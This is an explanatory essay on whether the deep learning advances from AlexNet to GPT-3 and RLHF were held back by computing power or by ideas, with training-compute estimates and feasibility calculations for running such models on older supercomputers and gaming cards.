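# Whether major deep learning advances were held back by computing power or by ideas

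## The advances in dispute and what they were built from

Deep learning is the method behind most present-day artificial intelligence. A program called a neural network learns a task by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until they fit a large set of examples, rather than by following rules written by a programmer. Four advances between 2012 and 2022 did much to make deep learning the dominant method: AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs; the transformer, a network design for text; the GPT models, which applied that design at growing scale; and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer.

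All of these advances look fairly simple in retrospect, and people who study AI disagree about why they came when they did. Some argue that several could have arrived years earlier, on machines that already existed, had anyone thought of them or taken them seriously. Others answer that the ideas, or similar ones, existed before computers were powerful enough to make them work. To judge between these positions, readers need some knowledge of what training a network involves and how researchers measure the computing power it uses.

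### What training involves and what it costs

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It multiplies them by its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, adds up the products and passes the sums through further layers of the same kind. The final output is another set of numbers, such as a probability for each object the photograph might show.

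Before training, the network's parameters are random, and so is its output. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network computes its output for a batch of examples and a formula measures how far that output is from the right answers. A backward pass then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. Each parameter moves a little in the direction that lowers the error. A large training run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times, with a new batch at each step.

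The natural unit for measuring this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in one training run of a model, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

For language models a short rule gives the total. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by following a single token, the word or word fragment that such a model handles as one unit. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Hence:

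training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers gives an estimated training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. One of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet would need about 6,300 years to do that much arithmetic, running continuously at its peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. This estimate leaves out some arithmetic specific to the transformer, which Brown and colleagues say is typically less than a tenth of the total.

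Where the details of a network are unknown, researchers work from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the run achieved. Epoch AI, a research institute, says in *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, that large runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applied both methods to AlexNet. The hardware method, with two graphics cards running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed, gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a direct count of the operations gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Such close agreement is lucky, as OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and figures of this kind can be trusted only to that precision.

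Training compute estimates also exclude experiment compute, which is used for failed attempts and trial runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system.

### The four advances

AlexNet, which dates from September 2012, classified images markedly better than earlier methods had. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Yann LeCun and colleagues had already used such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, but the Toronto group trained a much larger one on far more images, using two graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips, made for video games, carry out many multiplications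 at once, and few people in machine learning used them before 2012. According to Epoch AI, Krizhevsky and colleagues suggested that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results.

The transformer followed in June 2017. Until then the leading networks for text were recurrent, above all the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one step at a time and keeps a running summary. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so a chip built for parallel work is partly idle. Attention relates positions in a text directly. For each position, the network computes how relevant every other position is and takes a weighted average of their contents. Translation systems already used attention alongside recurrent networks. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention, so the network could process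 all positions of a training text at the same time. Their larger model beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs.

Estimates of that run differ by a factor of three. Vaswani and colleagues gave 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while Epoch AI lists 7.4 × 10¹⁸. Utilisation probably accounts for the gap. The higher figure implies that each chip sustained about 9.5 trillion FLOP/s, close to its rated peak. At a third of that speed, the total would be 7.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Neither figure includes the discarded versions. According to the paper, Niki Parmar, one of its eight authors, built and tested "countless model variants".

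GPT-style scaling covers three OpenAI models from 2018 to 2020. All three use pretraining, in which a network first learns to predict the next token across a large body of ordinary text. The next token in the text is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. GPT-1, from June 2018, was a transformer. OpenAI pretrained it on a few thousand books for a month on eight GPUs, then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on small labelled datasets for particular tasks. OpenAI credited the two-stage recipe to earlier work with LSTMs. GPT-1 was new in using a transformer, which could handle a wider range of tasks.

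GPT-2 (February 2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, found that it could begin to do tasks for which it had received no labelled examples. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four comparison systems that had trained on the test's 127,000 training examples. GPT-3 (May 2020) had over a hundred times as many parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. It scored 81.5 on CoQA without examples and 85.0 with a few in the prompt.

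The design changed very little between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Brown and colleagues described their method as the earlier one with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of model, data and length of training. They had some reason to expect an improvement, because a few months before, Kaplan and colleagues had found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. By their formula, ten times the compute, used in the best way, lowers the error by about 11 per cent. It was harder to foresee how such a reduction would affect practical abilities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable to get such capabilities merely from a larger model and more data.

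RLHF has the longest gap between first demonstration and wide use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the main network learned by trial and error to earn high scores from it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement that is hard to score with a hand-written formula. Christiano and colleagues traced reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings back to at least 2011 and described their own contribution as scaling it up to deep networks.

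OpenAI applied the method to text in stages, first to continuing passages in a given style and summarizing, then to following instructions in general. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstration answers written by people. They trained a reward model on human rankings of the model's outputs, then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used largely the same method.

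The extra training took little compute compared with pretraining. For the largest model, Ouyang and colleagues reported the equivalent of 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for learning from demonstrations and 5.2 × 10²¹ for the model that came out of reinforcement learning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the reward-model step at about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Together, the three steps come to roughly 2 per cent. But they require a model that has already been pretrained. Epoch AI includes that pretraining and lists InstructGPT at 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so whether RLHF looks like an advance that needed much compute depends on whether pretraining is counted.

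The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, except in the last row, where the figure comes from Ouyang and colleagues and covers only the added training.

| Advance | Date | What it did | Final run, FLOP | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | Classified photographs far better than earlier methods | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Replaced step-by-step reading with attention | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 16 |
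| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Combined the transformer with pretraining | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 38 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Began to do tasks without labelled examples | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Picked up tasks from a few examples in the prompt | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| RLHF (InstructGPT) | early 2022 | Made GPT-3 follow instructions | 5.2 × 10²¹, on top of GPT-3 | 11,000 |

The GPT-1 entry is the least certain. OpenAI's own estimate, based on hardware and running time, is 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than four times as high. On either figure, compute grew several thousandfold in the two years between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

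### Could they have come earlier?

The question for each advance is whether it could have come years earlier on the hardware that existed and, if so, what was missing. The missing piece may have been an idea, but it may also have been data, such as the million labelled photographs AlexNet needed, or funding, such as the sponsor GPT-3 needed. The transformer used several recent inventions besides attention, including residual connections, a way of wiring very deep networks that dates from December 2015, and the Adam training procedure, from December 2014. Anyone who argues that the transformer could have been built in 2012 has to show that these inventions could also have been made by then, or that it would have worked without them.

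The size of the final training runs offers some evidence for each side. Epoch AI lists a 2014 LSTM translator at 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, between seven and eight times the compute of the transformer's run. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the transformer surpassed the 2014 system on English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. Enough computing power for a run of the transformer's size was therefore available in 2014, though researchers may have lacked chips on which this particular design would run well. GPT-3, by contrast, largely reused GPT-2's recipe, and the visible difference was a run some 160 times larger.

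What existing hardware could do also depends on the budget, so a claim about what was possible in a given year needs to specify one. Epoch AI has calculated that graphics cards from 2012 could have handled a training run on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but that it would have taken 16 million of them, at a cost of about $5 billion. The cost of training a given model also falls quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that a slightly better model can now be trained for about $73. Both better methods and better chips contributed to that drop.

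Field-wide statistics do not settle the dispute either. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, and that growth in compute contributed even more to the overall improvement. These results measure how much the new methods helped once people had them, but do not show whether people could have found them sooner. The search itself may have depended on experiments that only newer machines made practical.

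Much of the present interest in these old cases comes from the prospect of AI systems that think through research problems many times faster than people do. If past advances were held back mainly by a lack of ideas, such systems could greatly speed up AI research, and some forecasts of rapid progress rely on that possibility. If the advances were held back by hardware, faster thinking would have done little to bring them forward, and AI systems doing research in the same position would also have to wait for chips.

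## What it means for computing power or ideas to be the limit

Computing power held an advance back if more or cheaper hardware would have brought it sooner, even if researchers had only the proposals already in circulation. They could still have tried those proposals on the new hardware. Ideas held an advance back if more, better or faster thinking would have brought it sooner on the hardware that existed.

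An advance is compute-limited if more hardware would have made it happen sooner but more thinking would not. It is idea-limited if more thinking would have made it happen sooner on the hardware that existed. Advances that either one would have sped up count as idea-limited, because people mainly disagree about whether thinking alone would have been enough.

Often more computing power and better ideas would each have helped. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares research to growing wheat with land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its water would lose much of its crop, while a farm with a hundred times as much water would gain little, because land would be the limit. Between those extremes, more land or more water would raise the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland think this middle range is wide for AI research, because the computing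 power used has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet. That growth is weak evidence at best, because the number of researchers grew over the same years.

Neither change would have helped if something else was missing. In *Nature of progress in deep learning*, Karpathy lists what AlexNet relied on besides faster chips. The list includes Google Image Search, which helped supply the labels for ImageNet, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace where paid workers cleaned them up. Interest in neural networks was also scarce. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a former Princeton student describes a lecture and a textbook from 2008 that made the field look like a backwater.

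Some of these missing inputs themselves depended on hardware, which makes the thought experiments harder to run. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* names four inputs to AI progress (ideas, data, hardware efficiency and money) and argues that hardware efficiency was the binding constraint for 70 years. Claude Shannon described the statistical prediction of English text in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, in 1957. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what a current frontier model needs, would have cost about $12 billion on the largest supercomputer of 2012 and costs about $105 million now. In 1946 it would have cost about 70 million times today's world economic output.

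MIT FutureTech also argues that more computing power would have brought the missing ideas sooner, because impressive results would have shown which directions were promising and attracted people and money. This is plausible, but it drops the condition that ideas stay fixed. With ideas fixed, extra hardware in 2012 would have produced larger LSTMs but not the transformer. If extra hardware can also lead to new ideas, nearly every advance looks limited by computing power, because more experiments help with almost anything. Advances can look limited by ideas for a similar reason, since more thinking about chip design produces better chips. Holding one factor fixed while varying the other keeps the two claims separate. Whether more of one would have led to more of the other needs its own evidence.

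### Four senses of "could have been done earlier"

People use this phrase for at least four different claims, each of which demands more than the one before it:

1. Possible: existing machines could have carried out the training run.
2. Affordable: somebody could have paid for it.
3. Discoverable: somebody could have found the method without knowing the answer.
4. Likely to catch on: somebody would have recognised the result as important and continued.

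The blogger dynomight considers whether GPT-2 could have been trained on BlueGene/L, the world's most powerful computer from 2004 to 2008. By November 2005 the machine could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dynomight puts GPT-2's training compute at about 10²¹ FLOP, so the run would have taken 41 days at full speed, or about four months at a third of that speed. The run was therefore possible, at least when judged by arithmetic speed alone.

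It was probably affordable too. BlueGene/L cost $290 million, so assuming a five-year working life, four months of use would have cost about $20 million before electricity. A government could have paid that. But the machine belonged to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which wanted it for work on nuclear weapons. One of dynomight's readers also doubted that anyone could have collected enough web text in 2005.

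It is much less clear whether anyone could have discovered GPT-2 in 2005. Nobody had the transformer, the Adam training procedure or modern ways of splitting text into tokens. Dynomight contrasts this with America's 1961 decision to go to the moon, when engineers already knew the physics and could plan how to reach the goal. In 2000 nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the models might become.

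Dynomight then imagines a civilisation that has to rebuild 2005-era technology after a collapse. All its people remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a statistical model that generates useful text. Dynomight guesses that they would build one earlier than happened in reality. They would not remember the method, but they would know that one exists. A fair test of whether a method was discoverable therefore has to withhold even that knowledge.

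Judging whether ideas were the limit also requires a standard for how likely the discovery was. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Ideas Behind Their Time (updated)* notes that in philosophy, a sufficiently clever person could in principle have had almost any idea at any time, so the useful question is what one could reasonably expect of particular people in a particular culture and period. For inventions, the Roots of Progress essay *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* treats a gap of a decade or more between an enabling technology and a commercial product as unsurprising. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok counts the Wright brothers' 1903 flight as barely late, although suitable engines made powered flight feasible in the late 1880s. This standard is coarse for deep learning, where only ten years separate AlexNet from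 ChatGPT.

Arguments about old hardware often show that a computation was possible and then assume that people could have discovered the method. One example involves a Pentium II computer running Windows 98 with 128 megabytes of memory. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how engineers bought the machine and copied a finished language model onto it. The model had 260,000 parameters, used the design of Meta's Llama 2 and generated short stories at 39 tokens per second. A model with 15 million parameters managed about one token per second. EXO Labs estimated that a model with a billion parameters would generate 0.0093 tokens per second, or one token every two minutes or so.

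After EXO Labs ran a small Llama model on a Windows 98 computer, the investor Marc Andreessen said, "We could have been talking to our computers for 30 years now," according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Windows 98 can run Meta's Llama AI model*. That would have required someone in the 1990s to find the method and train a model good enough to talk to. The experiment doesn't show that either was possible. Assuming about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the computer performed roughly 30 million FLOP/s. At that rate, training GPT-2 would take about a million years. A 1990s supercomputer would have been far faster, but its owners would still have needed to know what to train.

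The conclusion also treats a demonstration as if it were a practical product. (Roughly) Daily gives the example of the dandy horse, a wooden, two-wheeled forerunner of the bicycle. People could have built one in antiquity, but it was not very practical, and useful bicycles required the manufacturing technology of the later nineteenth century. Likewise, the date when a language model could first have been built depends on whether the term covers a generator of tiny stories or only a model that people would want to use.

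### Running a method and discovering it

A finished method may need far less compute than the search that produced it. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, gwern calls this a "Catch-22". With the right techniques, researchers could have built prototypes on the supercomputers of earlier decades that were impressive enough to justify the expense. But finding those techniques required many failed prototypes, and nobody would pay to run those on a supercomputer. In gwern's account, the search became practical only when computing was cheap enough for researchers to fail repeatedly on almost no funding.

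Some AI companies today also spend much more on compute for the work before a final training run than for the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Only part of the remainder was search, since it also paid for generating training data and training models that the companies never released.

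If leading companies used much of their experimental compute to search for ideas that work, companies that learn from them should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) points out that published experiments behind past discoveries understate the compute researchers used, because failures go unreported, but may overstate the compute they needed, because they could have used it more efficiently.

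A popular test of whether a field is short of ideas is to imagine that it receives a textbook from the future. A commenter on the post *Reasons compute may not drive AI capabilities growth* describes two researchers. Alice finds it hard to think of promising methods, but the ones she finds usually work. Bob can think of many, but most of them fail. Alice is more likely to believe that ideas are the limit, since with the textbook she could write the program and train it at once. Bob is more likely to think compute is the limit, because he has to run experiments to rule out his bad ideas.

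But the textbook would help Bob just as much, by sparing him all the failed experiments. If it would speed up a field, that shows only that the final runs were feasible. To call the field idea-limited, one has to show that people could have written the textbook by thinking, with no more experiments than their machines allowed. The programmer Bram Cohen argues in *There's Only One Idea In AI* that a paper written in 1995 could have advanced AI "by decades". It would have described layers of multiplications followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This arrangement keeps the training signal from fading in deep networks. The paper would also have reported that the method demonstrably works, which its author would have had to run experiments to know.

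Researchers may also need computing power to persuade others that an idea works, and estimates of the compute used in the original experiments leave this out. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, said that people in the 1990s had good ideas but could run only very small demonstrations, which "did not convince anyone". Sutskever thinks this has changed, citing AlexNet, which used two GPUs, and the transformer paper, in which no experiment used more than 64. He has an interest in this view, because his company, SSI, has raised less money than its largest rivals and needs modest experiments to be enough. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after people had validated it at higher and higher levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed.

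### More researchers, better researchers and faster researchers

"More thinking" can mean a larger number of researchers, more capable ones, or researchers who work through each problem faster. These changes have different effects, and an advance might have been short of only one of them. Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies that have the same total compute:

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Working time | Ability |
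|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | one week | nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | one year | the usual mix |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | all world-class |

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress, and that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. They argue that anyone who expects SlowCorp to do badly should expect AutomatedCorp to do very well, unless there is some reason gains in labour matter less than losses. The comparison can expose inconsistent intuitions, but the multipliers are guesses. It also can't show which of the three properties matters most, because all three change together.

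Adding people is the least reliable way to add thinking. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they will not do it in ten minutes, because they must find, make and test improvements over several rounds. Large groups also duplicate work and have to coordinate. If compute is fixed, additional researchers share the same machines, so each can run fewer experiments.

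Faster researchers would shorten only the parts of each round that consist of thinking. GPT-1's pretraining took a month, and someone who thinks 50 times faster would still have to wait for such a run to finish, unless more chips could shorten it. Trammell notes that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run proportionally.

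Better researchers can save compute directly, by choosing experiments that are more likely to work. Variety among researchers also matters. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, because the hundred would all have had the same biases. A claim that an advance was limited by ideas is therefore incomplete without an account of what was lacking. If few people worked on neural networks in 2008, more people might have helped. If many people saw a good idea but dismissed it, the field needed better judgement, which more researchers or faster ones might not have provided.

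### Ideas that people ignored and ideas that they could not test

Some ideas appeared in print long before anyone made much use of them. According to gwern, researchers introduced residual connections in the 1980s "to no effect", and others reinvented them in 2015. Residual connections help to train very deep networks, and gwern argues that early machines could not run networks large enough for such techniques to matter. On that account, the idea was compute-limited in the 1980s, because researchers needed faster machines, not further thought, to see its value. Ideas may have become the limit later. If the machines of 2010 could already train networks deep enough to benefit, the remaining delay was idea-limited, because nobody had seen the use of residual connections even though they were already in print.

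Early publication therefore doesn't show that anyone at the time could have picked the idea out from the many bad ideas published alongside it.

In other cases, the hardware was sufficient but people still left known techniques unused. *Reasons compute may not drive AI capabilities growth* describes a contest, begun in October 2017, to train an image classifier on ImageNet quickly and cheaply. The baseline took 10 days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, the fastest entry took 18 minutes and cost $35. Much of the difference came from using more and newer chips, but training time on a single Google chip of the same type also fell from about 12 hours to 3. The main techniques were already known, but applying them took engineering work.

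According to the post, this suggests that compute was plentiful, since researchers short of it would have adopted the techniques sooner. A commenter replied that more compute probably cost less than the engineers' time. Either way, the gain came from extra work on the same machines, so it was idea-limited by the definition above, even though it required no new ideas.

The opposite difficulty arises when an idea shows its advantage only on machines that do not yet exist. Such a method is scale-dependent, meaning that its advantage over older methods changes with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests whether the largest gains in language modelling came from scale-dependent methods by training LSTMs and older and newer transformers at a range of sizes. Gwern describes how a scale-dependent method can lose out to others for decades. On small machines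 it performs worse than methods that build in researchers' knowledge of the problem, so it attracts little research, and its poor record makes forecasts of later success sound like wishful thinking.

The Roots of Progress describes the evidence that would show an invention had to wait for a technology: a strong motive, several earlier attempts, a measurable shortfall in them, and a new component that removed the shortfall. The electronic computer meets this standard. Engineers had built working machines with electromechanical relays, and ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes, multiplied over 2,000 times faster than one of them. The equivalent evidence in deep learning would be a method that people seriously tried on slow chips, that fell measurably short, and that succeeded on faster chips with little else changed.

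If nobody could test an idea, computing power seems to have been the limit, though this depends on how capable we assume the researchers to be. A good enough theorist might have worked out on paper that a method would improve with scale, and used that result to argue for a larger machine. Gwern argues that people are not clever enough to invent everything required without trial and error, or to prove that it works without running it. This claim is about human researchers, so it leaves open how much experimentation a better reasoner would need.

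## The earliest date at which the hardware would have sufficed

Whether the machines of a given year could have carried out a particular training run is largely a matter of arithmetic. The answer is a feasibility date: the earliest year in which existing hardware could have done the run, within a stated budget and run length. The calculation begins with a division:

training time = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

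The peak speed here is the combined peak speed of all the chips. The cost depends on the price of the machine, the share of its working life the run takes up, and the electricity. Utilisation of 25 per cent is a reasonable, slightly cautious assumption for old hardware, since it is a little below what AlexNet and large modern runs achieved.

A training run can pass this test and still be impossible. The model may not fit in the machine's memory, or the links between chips may be too slow. Computers can store a decimal number in 64, 32 or 16 bits, and many chips work faster with fewer bits, so the quoted speed may not apply to the format the run uses. There may also be too few chips on sale, or too little text to train on.

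### GPT-2 on a supercomputer from 2005

Dynomight's estimate that training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L would take 41 days assumes a speed of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), a ranking of the world's fastest computers, gives that speed as BlueGene/L's measured result on Linpack, which tests how fast a computer solves a very large set of equations. The theoretical peak was 3.67 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and at 25 per cent of that the run would take 126 days.

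The amount of computing that GPT-2 needed is less certain than the speed of the machine. OpenAI did not publish the figure. Estimates differ by a factor of 13, and dynomight chose a round number within that range, 10²¹.

| Basis of the estimate | GPT-2's training FLOP | Days at Linpack speed | Days at 25% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens, with one pass through the text | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 8 | 24 |
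| Unsourced reports of two days on 256 Google chips | 8 × 10²⁰ | 33 | 101 |
| Dynomight's round figure | 10²¹ | 41 | 126 |
| Comparison with a similar-sized model from DeepMind's Gopher family | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 103 | 315 |

Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about how much text the model processed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher model as trained on 300 billion tokens, about 14 times the text in GPT-2's collection. OpenAI made several passes through that collection when training GPT-2. The lowest estimate would be right for one pass, the highest for about 14, and dynomight's figure for about five. Even the highest estimate gives a training run of less than a year.

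Blue Gene/L had enough memory to train GPT-2. Training with Adam requires at least four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, the direction in which to adjust it, and two running averages. At four bytes per number, GPT-2 needs 24 gigabytes. *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) describes a machine with 65,536 nodes, each a small computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers would have had to spread each copy of GPT-2 over about 50 nodes, and in practice over more, to leave room for intermediate results. The whole machine had 32 terabytes, over a thousand times what one copy needs.

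Spreading a model over many nodes creates traffic between them. When several copies of a model train on different examples, they have to combine their results after every step. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each copy must then receive about two numbers per parameter. For GPT-2 that is 12 gigabytes per step. If each copy occupied 128 nodes, every node would receive about 94 megabytes. A node had six incoming links of 1.4 gigabits per second, or about one gigabyte per second in total, so this would take roughly a tenth of a second. Nodes sharing a copy would also have to exchange intermediate results, which might add a few seconds. With half a million tokens per step, the 126-day run allows 49 seconds for each step, so the links look fast enough.

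BlueGene/L was unusually well suited to this kind of work because IBM had given it a separate network for operations such as adding up numbers held on many nodes. Moreira and Salapura also report that QBox, a scientific program used at the Livermore laboratory, ran at more than half of the machine's peak speed. This makes 25 per cent of peak plausible for a well-written training program, though nobody had written one. The practical methods that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite for training very large models across many chips date from 2019 and later. Any estimate of when the hardware would have sufficed therefore assumes some later knowledge of software as well as of the model.

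The number format would not have been a problem, since Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than training requires. Getting the training text would have been harder. GPT-2 was trained on over eight million web documents that OpenAI found through links Reddit users had upvoted, and Reddit opened only in 2005. Someone would have had to find another large source of readable text.

The cost was lower than dynomight's figures suggest. LLNL's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002) shows that the $290 million paid for two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Purple. Electricity for a 126-day run, at six cents per kilowatt-hour, would have added only about $260,000 to a bill of at most about $20 million.

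### Sixteen million gaming cards

Epoch AI's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) calculates how large a training run would have been possible in 2012 with an unlimited budget and the GTX 580, the consumer gaming card used to train AlexNet. The simulator, based on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's theory, searches for the best way to divide a run among chips and estimates how much time the chips lose moving data. In the simulation, the largest run that could finish in three months without a serious loss of utilisation was 10²⁶ FLOP.

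The best arrangement used 1,024 copies of the model. Each copy's layers were divided into 32 groups, and the arithmetic within each layer was divided among 512 cards. Multiplying these numbers gives 16.8 million cards, which Erdil and Besiroglu round to 16 million. Their total cost of $5 billion assumes about $300 per card. They estimate that the chips that trained GPT-4 cost about $400 million.

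At peak speed, 16.8 million cards would do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the published result implies utilisation of a little under 50 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu mark several of the inputs as speculative, including the share of peak speed that a card can sustain (85 per cent), the delay before each matrix multiplication (22.5 millionths of a second) and the delay in sending a message between cards (5 millionths of a second). The last figure seems especially optimistic, because the run would need two million eight-card computers and the simulation gives every message between them the same short delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real runs to fall short of their model's results.

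Memory would again have been adequate. Each copy of a trillion-parameter model, split across 16,384 cards, would take up about one gigabyte per card, and a GTX 580 had three.

The supply of cards is a much bigger obstacle. *Graphics Add-in Board Shipments down 6.5% from Last Quarter* (Dow, 2012) reports that keen gamers bought about three million high-end cards a year, at an average price of about $300. The run would have used more than five years' supply of these cards. Manufacturers shipped 16.1 million graphics cards of all grades in the last quarter of 2011, but most were cheaper and slower. An order this large would also have raised the price, so $5 billion is too low even for the cards alone. That figure also excludes the computers, network and buildings.

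The imagined run would use 16 million cards, about 860 times as many GPUs as Titan, the fastest supercomputer of late 2012. Titan had 18,688, according to ORNL, the Tennessee laboratory that operated it. At Titan's power use per GPU, the 16 million cards would draw about 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. If each card failed once in five years on average, one would fail about every ten seconds.

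Erdil and Besiroglu found a limit set by the chips' speed and connections, but nobody could have bought and operated enough chips to reach it. The same chips are much more promising for smaller training runs, where supply and breakdowns matter less.

### The price of a frontier model since 1946

MIT FutureTech prices a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on old machines using the cost per operation, which is the cost of a machine and its electricity divided by the number of operations the machine could do over its working life.

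| Hardware | Speed assumed | Other inputs | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 FLOP/s, always at full speed | $487,000 to build, nine-year life | about 9 × 10²¹ |
| Titan, 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 25% utilisation | $97 million to build and upgrade, seven-year life | 12 billion |
| Nvidia H100 chips, 2026 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip at 40% utilisation | rental at $1.50 per chip per hour | 105 million |

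ENIAC could perform about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP over its nine-year working life, so the run would require about 700 trillion such machines, each running for nine years. No plausible correction to the inputs could make that feasible.

MIT FutureTech says that cost fell 719 trillion-fold between ENIAC and Titan, but its own figures give about 7 × 10¹¹, so "trillion" should be "billion". The same mistake affects its claim that this fall was more than six trillion times as large as the fall since 2012. The correct ratio is about six billion. These corrections do not change the dollar estimates or the conclusion that most of the fall in cost came before 2012.

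MIT FutureTech's $12 billion figure for Titan spreads the price of the machine over seven years. One Titan would take about 470 years to complete the run, so the figure is the price of about 67 Titans running for seven years each, which is too long to wait for a model. Finishing in three months would take about 1,900 Titans, which would cost roughly $185 billion to buy. The $12 billion price holds only if other users pay for the machines for the rest of the seven years.

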